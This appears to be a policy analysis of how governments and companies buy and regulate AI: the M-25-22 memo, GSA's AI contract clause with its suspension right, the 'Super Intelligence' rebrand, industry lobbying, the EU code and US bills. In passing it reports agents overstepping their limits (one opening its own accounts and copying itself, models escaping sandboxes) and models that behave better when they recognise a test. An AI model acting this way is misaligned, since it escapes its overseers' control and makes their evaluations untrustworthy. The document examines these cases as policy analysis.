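When US federal agencies buy AI, they follow memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). Vought issued it as director of the White House budget office, and it applies to tenders from the end of September 2025. It exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and common products that include some AI, such as word processors.

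The memo doesn't mention AGI. It applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, access to housing or credit, safety or critical infrastructure. Like the EU's AI Act, it bases these rules on how a system is used rather than how capable it is.

The memo is strongest on testing. Agencies must try out proposed systems before choosing one, as far as practicable, and should ask for demonstrations in conditions close to real use. The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined, and the supplier should not be able to see that data.

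Secret test data stops a supplier from tuning its product to the questions, but an AI can still recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The memo also says the test data should be as similar as possible to the data in real use. That makes a test harder to recognise, though the memo gives a different reason.

Vought also tells agencies that pay suppliers for results to consider carefully whether their metrics are "correctly tied to desired business and mission outcomes". This advice would have helped the distributor whose sales agent met its target with orders that customers could return.

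The memo covers stopping a system in less detail. It encourages agencies to require suppliers to correct unacceptable behaviour, and to return to the previous version if a new one performs badly. Where practicable, agencies should also decide in advance what would make them retire a system. These measures suit a product that gets worse over weeks or months. The memo has no provision for an emergency stop or incident reports.

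For high-impact AI, however, contracts must also comply with a companion memo, M-25-21. According to National Law Review, that memo requires safeguards for human intervention, and agencies must pause or end any high-impact use that doesn't meet its minimum requirements. This duty to stop using a system falls on the agency and is different from requiring the supplier to prove that the system will stop.

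M-25-22 discusses dependence on a single supplier at much greater length. It requires agencies to include contract terms that keep switching affordable, such as data portability, knowledge transfer and transparent pricing. Their stated purpose is competition, but they also guard against the dependence that Chin and colleagues describe, because a buyer that can change suppliers in a week has less reason to leave a misbehaving agent running.

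European public bodies can ask for more by using the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, a voluntary template. The version for high-risk systems follows the AI Act closely. It requires the supplier to make sure that people can override the system's output and interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. A city that attaches these clauses to a contract in 2026 has a contractual right to these controls more than a year before the Act's own rules for high-risk uses apply.

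### The federal contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many US agencies use, has gone further than the memo. Its first draft of a standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to AI in general and took its definition of American AI from M-25-22. In June, GSA published a second draft with a narrower title, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The second draft was about protecting government data inside large language models.

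The final version of the clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers chatbots, agents, document tools and similar products when a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause overrides conflicting terms in the supplier's own agreements, so a supplier can't use its standard terms of service to take back a right the clause gives the agency.

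The most important of those rights for control is the right to suspend use of the system. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the clause: "The Government retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with performance problems. Now an agency doesn't have to wait for a failure before suspending use, or resume use once the supplier says it has fixed one.

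But a right to suspend is useful only if there is a way to use it, and the clause would not have helped anyone find the runaway agent's other accounts.

The supplier must also report, within seven days, any material change that significantly weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias or makes the output less accurate. Periodic testing alone can miss such a change until the next test. If an agent places 200 orders a day and an update weakens its guardrails just after a quarterly test, the buyer might not find out for 90 days, by which time the agent would have placed 18,000 orders. With a notice after seven days, the buyer would find out after 1,400 orders.

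It is less clear whether a supplier would have to report that a model had become harder to monitor. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, although Astra also stayed within its permitted scope better. A supplier that switched its product to Astra could argue that the behavioural constraints had improved. An agency could run its own tests for the problem, because the clause lets it use automated assessments for safety and any other factor it chooses.

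A separate 72-hour deadline applies to material violations of the clause. This differs from what safety engineers mean by incident reporting. The clause protects data, so an agent that sent government files to a stranger would probably trigger the deadline, but one that ordered far too much printer paper might not.

If the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failure, the clause caps the supplier's liability for decommissioning the system at 25 per cent of the value of the affected order. On a $400,000 order, the supplier would pay at most $100,000. If removing the system cost $250,000, the agency would have to pay the other $150,000, which gives it a reason to hesitate before stopping the system.

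| What the buyer asks about | M-25-22 | GSA's final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Demonstrations, and tests before the award | Automated assessments by the government |
| Reliability | Regular monitoring; performance standards for new versions encouraged | "Reasonable efforts" at factual answers that admit uncertainty |
| Human override | Only through M-25-21, for high-impact AI | Not among the supplier's general duties |
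| Shutdown | Rollback encouraged; criteria for retirement; pause for non-compliant high-impact AI | Right to suspend use at any time |
| Incident reporting | None | 72 hours for material violations; seven days for weaker guardrails |
| Loss of control | None | Indirect, through notice of weaker behavioural constraints |

### Who changed the clause

Suppliers had a documented influence on this text. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to a requirement for "unbiased AI principles". GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. The phrase about unbiased AI is mostly gone from the final clause, and suppliers don't have to pass the rules on foreign control down to fully open models. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo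 to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final language includes changes industry groups had asked for, and GSA says it integrated feedback.

Crediting a particular sentence to a particular company is harder. Nvidia wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model’s authorship", and the final clause binds subcontractors only if they handle government data. The two match closely, but other commenters may have made the same point, and GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line account of its changes. Jessica Tillipman, an academic lawyer, had proposed a test similar to one of the new definitions, so companies weren't the only ones whose ideas appeared in the text.

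The suppliers' reported objections were about data, ideology, open-source models and compliance costs. They are good evidence that companies can change what a government buyer demands, but there is no evidence that the companies' descriptions of AGI affected those demands. The wider right to suspend use favours the buyer, so suppliers probably did not ask for it.

That change might instead reflect the year's incidents with AI agents. News that OpenAI's models had escaped a sandbox came out in July, between the second draft and the final clause. The timing fits, but GSA attributed its revisions to feedback on the draft and didn't mention the incident. It also isn't unusual for a government to want a right to suspend. A comment or an internal memo that cited the escape would be evidence of a link.

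### Treating models as insiders

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has given buyers advice that fits the incidents better. In October 2026, he argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, according to TNW's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). He added that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

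This is close to the view of agents as "digital insiders" in a playbook McKinsey had published by November 2025. Nadella may have reached the idea independently, since companies have long guarded against their own staff and the comparison is obvious.

The comparison changes what a buyer would ask. A company doesn't give a new finance director sole control of the bank account, even one with excellent references, and it keeps a record of what the director signs. By the same reasoning, the distributor would give the agent its own identity, limit its access, and keep the logs where the agent can't edit them. It would also ask the supplier to show that the agent can be stopped halfway through an order. The distributor would need all of these measures even if the supplier promised that the agent was reliable.

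Nadella's advice has a limit that also applies to human insiders. But an employer can dismiss a dishonest director and call the police, and the director knows this. An agent that has copied itself or opened accounts elsewhere may not be deterred by either. The advice also suits Microsoft's business, which includes software for managing identities and access, though that doesn't make it bad advice.

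So far there is little sign that contracts reflect the advice. GSA's clause came out before the advice, and its contractual right to suspend use corresponds to only one part of it.

### "Super Intelligence" in federal purchasing

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents, as far as the law allows. This label can enter tenders more directly than any other in use, because the agencies that write them have to use it.

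The order, as quoted by Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, applies the new term to whatever existing US law calls artificial intelligence. The legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set, which includes a spam filter. Like the ISO/IEC definition, it less clearly covers a system that replaced those objectives with its own.

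The order therefore doesn't change which products a rule covers, a point the law firm Arnold & Porter also makes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Existing contracts keep their wording too, according to Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*. The firm expects the new term to appear in tenders and other purchasing documents, and notes that NIST has begun to update its communications. Under the order, the president's science adviser must also propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, which could change the scope of the rules if Congress adopts it.

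Officials have mostly complied, though unevenly. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that extends the term to emails, speeches and job titles but exempts legal language. Giella found that the department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, calls it a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

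The Department of Energy's announcement of research awards is the closest of these examples to a purchasing document. The department now says the awards will advance "Super Intelligence for science", but the people who named the projects mostly haven't had to adopt that wording. Half of the 12 projects it lists from its Office of Science still have "AI" in their names.

GSA's clause doesn't settle the question either. It refers to large language models, but GSA posted the memo containing it on 28 September, a day before the order. A fairer test would compare tenders for similar products from before and after the order, and check whether suppliers' bids changed in more than vocabulary.

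State governments may slow the spread of the term. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". A supplier that sells to both California and the federal government would need two sets of brochures, or one that uses both terms. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* treats the order as a terminology problem for companies' governance programmes, which have to match their internal rules to the words in the law.

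ISO/IEC 22989 describes AGI so vaguely that a supplier could truthfully use the term for an ordinary chatbot. A purchasing officer can avoid being misled by asking what the product does in a test.

### AI risks in securities filings

Public companies in the United States have to disclose the risks that matter to investors. These disclosures can help show whether buyers worry about AI more than their questionnaires suggest. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) that 72 per cent of the large companies in that index reported at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12 per cent in 2023.

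Damage to reputation was the most common concern, cited by 38 per cent of companies, while 20 per cent cited cybersecurity. Neither AGI nor loss of control was among the leading categories. The list resembles the advice in McKinsey's explainer, which also covers cybersecurity and leaves out AI that people can't correct. However, the companies could have reached the same list by looking at what had already cost other firms money.

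The counts are also an imperfect guide to what companies believe. Lawyers have a reason to add a risk once competitors disclose it, because shareholders may sue over an omission. A company that feared a runaway agent might describe it as a cybersecurity risk or an operational failure. The figures predate the incidents of 2026, so the next round of annual reports will be a better test of whether they changed what companies consider material.

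## What these companies tell lawmakers

IBM and several trade associations ask lawmakers to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. They may believe that AGI is too distant to legislate for, want to avoid compliance costs and lawsuits, or think that an AI system's danger depends on how people use it.

These explanations lead to different predictions. A company that thinks risk depends on use should accept strict, binding rules for dangerous uses. A company that mainly wants to save money should resist audits and liability even for those uses. A company that bases its advice only on the belief that AGI is distant should change that advice as AI improves.

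### IBM and the wrench

IBM calls its position "precision regulation". According to American Banker, the co-directors of its policy lab set it out in a 2020 blog post, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. IBM's policy paper *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Hagemann and Leclerc, 2023) says companies should test AI for bias before they deploy it and again during use.

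In May 2023, Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told a US Senate subcommittee that rules for AI should depend mainly on how it is used. *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023) compares AI to a wrench, which people can use to assemble a desk or an aeroplane. The rules for desks and aeroplanes depend mainly on their use, not on the wrench. Similarly, she argued, Congress should be stricter with a system that supports decisions on credit or employment than with a chatbot that recommends restaurants.

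Montgomery also asked for binding rules that would require companies using AI for high-risk purposes to assess its impact, and developers to disclose the data they used to train a model. This supports the view that IBM really thought risk depended on use, although a company may also support light rules to avoid stricter ones.

An open letter that spring had demanded a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. She saw no need for one, because "these systems are within our control today". That was a reasonable judgement about the AI of 2023, but she didn't say how Congress would know when it was no longer true.

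At a hearing where IBM also testified, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the United States needed a new framework for deciding who pays when AI causes harm. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, written a few weeks later, IBM's Montgomery (2023) disagreed, saying that existing common law would mostly be enough. She also wanted federal law to override state laws on similar matters, and regulators rather than private lawsuits to enforce the rules. However, she opposed giving AI companies the legal shield that protects online platforms from liability for their users' posts. In an opinion article, Montgomery (2023) urged Congress to use existing agencies rather than create a new one.

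In 2023, IBM's most demanding request was that the law require impact assessments for high-risk AI. By February 2025, IBM had dropped it. IBM's *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), a letter to the new Trump administration, recommends "voluntary impact assessments (not mandatory third-party audits)" for these systems. Compliance cost and the change of government are better explanations for this shift than IBM's views on risk or AGI, since the new administration had asked how to reduce burdens on AI companies. A belief that risk depends on use can't explain the shift, because the high-risk uses were much the same. Neither can a belief that AGI is distant, because assessing a lending system has nothing to do with AGI.

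IBM conceded in the letter that new approaches "may be warranted at some point" for foundation models, but it did not say what evidence would justify acting. It said the consequences of an imprecise rule were too great to risk untested solutions.

IBM took the same position in later statements. David Cox, who runs AI models at IBM Research, told senators that a model that summarises company filings needs different rules from one that trades on its own (*Testimony of David Cox*, 2025). He listed slow adoption among the "biggest risks". He used the phrase "lose control" once, about employees who give sensitive data to a supplier their company hasn't vetted.

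In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025), Krishna argued that mail fraud and consumer protection laws already apply to people who "purposefully misuse AI". He regretted that the Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. In *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order* (June 2026), he applauded a federal order on AI and cybersecurity. According to PYMNTS, he has also asked regulators for a "Goldilocks" middle ground, warning that too little oversight would leave the risks unchecked.

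IBM has never said that precision regulation depends on a forecast, and the policy barely changed while AI improved greatly. Krishna's scepticism about AGI is still consistent with the idea that IBM sees no urgency.

The wrench comparison works well for most business software, where the same model might draft an email or help reject a mortgage application. It works less well for an agent, because an agent chooses what to do next. A regulator who sorted AI by use would probably have put the warehouse agent in the lowest category, since its job was to reorder stock. Its use changed when it opened its own accounts, which nobody had assigned it to do. Krishna's laws against deliberate misuse wouldn't help much either, because no person misused the agent.

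IBM could answer that spending money without supervision is itself a high-risk use, like Cox's example of autonomous trading. A law could then require any agent that handles payments to have spending limits, logs and a tested way to stop it. That rule would be sensible and compatible with precision regulation, but IBM didn't propose it in any of these statements.

Machine-builders don't judge components by use alone, either. The parts of the robot cell's stop circuit also had to be reliable enough.

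### Letters about the AI Action Plan

IBM's 2025 letter was one of 10,068 responses the US government published after asking for advice on its AI Action Plan, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*. The government wanted to know how to sustain American "AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies.

Besides IBM, two large associations responded: the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), which represents manufacturers of all sizes, and Business Roundtable, which represents more than 200 chief executives. These three letters allow a comparison between a software vendor, manufacturers, and big business in general, but they can't represent all ten thousand, and none came from a consultancy or an individual manufacturer.

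| | IBM | NAM | Business Roundtable |
|---|---|---|---|
| What new rules should cover | Specific high-risk uses that existing law misses | Specific uses, after a review of existing rules | Gaps in existing law, with attention to use |
| How to check compliance | Voluntary assessments; no mandatory outside audits | Self-assessment; outside audits only in exceptional cases | Voluntary standards; limited reporting |
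| AGI in the advice on regulation | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Loss of control in the advice on regulation | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Shutdown in the advice on regulation | No mention | No mention | No mention |

The government invited complaints about burdens, which partly explains why these companies didn't mention AGI. But respondents were free to raise it, and Anthropic's response to the same request told the government to expect AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027.

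NAM was the most open about cost. In *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, Crain (2025) wrote on its behalf that federal rules of all kinds cost small manufacturers more than $50,000 per employee each year. The figure comes from a study that NAM published. Crain also described a "human-in-the-loop" approach in which manufacturers mostly use AI to support workers' decisions. This practice gives the use-based view some support, because a worker who can ignore bad advice is a safeguard.

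NAM's letter also contains a strong argument against regulating only how AI is used. Crain pointed out that such rules put most of the burden on the company that deploys the AI, but that the AI's performance also depends on how the developer built and trained it. He wrote that manufacturers therefore have a "critical need" to see into that process. He asked NIST to work with industry on best practices for giving them this visibility, and to promote those practices in international standards bodies such as ISO/IEC.

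This was a request for more control over suppliers, on a voluntary basis, mainly to help manufacturers adopt AI and satisfy regulators. Granting it would also help with loss of control, because a deployer can limit an agent's permissions but, without information from the developer, has little idea whether the agent tends to evade those limits.

In a footnote, Crain cites research and development as a use of AI that usually creates "little to no risk" and so needs little or no regulation. That is sensible for a company designing a better pump, but at a frontier lab, AI that does research on AI could lead to recursive self-improvement. A general exemption for research would therefore cover one of the uses that most worry people at these labs.

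Business Roundtable wanted regulation to address "real-world threats rather than conjectural harm". Loss of control would have counted as conjectural in March 2025, but sixteen months later the sandbox escape by OpenAI's models became public. This standard protects businesses from rules based on pure imagination and works well when the first accidents are small enough to learn from, but it doesn't protect against a first accident that people can't reverse.

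The US Chamber of Commerce took a similar position in the introduction to its *USCC AI Action Plan 31425* (2025), where it favoured listing existing laws, finding the gaps and filling them according to risk. Unlike IBM, though, the Chamber saw some value in a new institution. In 2023 it had asked senators to create an office to coordinate AI policy outside national security, under a new assistant secretary of commerce.

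Siemens has given Congress much the same picture of AI as it gives shareholders. In testimony to a House committee, Humpton described a system that monitors 10,000 machines for a carmaker and helps workers anticipate failures six months ahead. In March 2026, Siemens testified at a Senate hearing titled "Less Hype, More Help" (Siemens, 2026). According to NAM's *Siemens on Capitol Hill*, Siemens vice president Brittany Ng contrasted "abstract artificial intelligence" with AI on factory floors. Siemens asked the government to treat digital capability as core industrial infrastructure and to buy accordingly. These requests fit all three explanations equally well, since a company can want faster adoption whatever it thinks about AGI.

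### The European code of practice and the AI Act

European lawmakers have asked companies more directly about losing control of AI. Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI between November 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. The first draft listed six types of systemic risk, including loss of control, the use of AI to automate AI research, and large-scale discrimination. The final code requires developers of the most capable models to assess four: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

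Loss of control stayed in the code through months of industry comment, while discrimination moved to a list of risks that developers only have to consider. Automated AI research also stayed, as a capability that can contribute to other risks. Companies commented extensively on the code's burdens, and the European office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, still called them disproportionate in the final version.

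IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and the enterprise software company ServiceNow had signed the code by August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No large industrial manufacturer had signed, but few of them train general-purpose models.

IBM was willing to sign a text that names loss of control, but signing demanded much less of IBM than of OpenAI. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. IBM specialises in smaller models, so it probably committed mainly to the chapters on transparency and copyright.

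Manufacturers focused on the EU AI Act. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz, asked the European Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the Act's rules for high-risk AI and general-purpose models. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules. The chief executives of Siemens and the software company SAP told the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that they wanted the EU to revise its rules on AI and data, not just delay them.

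The companies got part of what they wanted. The EU postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by a year for AI in regulated products, but the rules for general-purpose models took effect on time in August 2025. One official reason for the postponement was missing technical standards, so it can't be attributed to the letter alone.

The cost of compliance best explains this campaign, but manufacturers also had a reasonable argument that the AI Act duplicates existing law. The maker of a packing robot already has to meet machinery law, and the robot's stop circuit works whether or not the AI Act applies, so a delay may remove paperwork without removing a safeguard. No such older rule covers a company that uses an AI agent to allocate shifts, and the duties the EU postponed include providing a way to stop the agent.

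### The White House accord

In September 2026 the United States chose voluntary promises. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump on the 29th, the day he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term in its title. Nvidia was the only signatory from outside the frontier labs. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

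1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

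The first layer covers a model that breaks into other systems without anyone telling it to, which is closer to loss of control than anything in the three Action Plan letters. By then, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The reported terms don't require companies to be able to shut a model down, though a company could hardly contain a model without some way of stopping it.

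The promise to hire an outside auditor also goes beyond what IBM, NAM and Business Roundtable had wanted the law to require, but it is not legally binding. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In December 2026, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month.

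IBM and Salesforce didn't sign the 2026 accord. In 2023, both had joined Adobe, Nvidia, Palantir and three other companies in voluntarily promising the Biden administration safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. The 2026 accord covers companies that train frontier models, and the White House may not have invited any others, so IBM and Salesforce didn't necessarily refuse to sign.

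This division of labour suits enterprise vendors. Salesforce sells a product that relies on Anthropic's Claude, so its customers benefit if Anthropic keeps its promises, and Salesforce doesn't have to hire an auditor to check them. But under this arrangement, nobody has promised to check what happens once the model is inside Salesforce's software with access to a customer's data.

### Three bills in Congress

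Congress has been considering binding rules, including the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The bill covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the AI bills that passed House committees over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September.

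Business groups have argued mostly about a different part of the bill. Its first version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas the bill covered. In November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep stronger protections. The revision would give companies minimum national standards, but not the single set of national rules that many of them want.

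CCIA leads the campaign for a single rulebook. In November 2025, its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and doesn't include the cost of accidents that state laws might have prevented. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted 131 of them.

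Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA wasn't among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the original bill, but that is only weak evidence that CCIA opposed it. CCIA did ask Connecticut's governor to veto the state's broad AI law because of the risk of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

CCIA's stated reason for this campaign, the cost of following many laws, explains it better than a belief that AGI is distant or the view that regulation should target uses. The argument for a single rulebook would be the same if AGI arrived tomorrow, and different states could all regulate uses and still contradict each other.

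The other two bills go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

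IBM, NAM, Business Roundtable and CCIA don't appear to have taken a public position on either the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act. IBM's earlier statements suggest that it would object to several parts of them, since it opposed a new regulator and a new liability framework in 2023 and mandatory outside audits in 2025. But IBM made those statements before the incidents of 2026, and its position may have changed.

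The Business Software Alliance (BSA), an enterprise group, has been more specific about frontier models. It has proposed a national framework for their safety that would override state laws on that subject, but not all state AI laws. It thus accepts that some rules should apply to the models themselves, and it gives national security and weapons of mass destruction as reasons. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that BSA also asked lawmakers in December 2026 to protect access to models that anyone can download and run, citing benefits such as lower costs.

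The second request makes control harder because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. In its 2025 letter, IBM argued that openness also improves safety because more people can find and fix flaws, and that the evidence of extra risk was thin. That argument is fair for bugs and bias, but it leaves open how a regulator with the power to block a dangerous model would deal with one that is already on thousands of computers.

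Manufacturers have their own reason to look closely at the SAFE AI Act. If the warehouse agent broke into another company's systems, the victim might sue the distributor, which didn't help train the model and couldn't inspect it. Making the developer liable would shift some of that cost to the company best able to prevent the break-in. NAM has already told the government that its members can't see enough of how their suppliers train AI, so a stronger law on liability may be in manufacturers' commercial interest.
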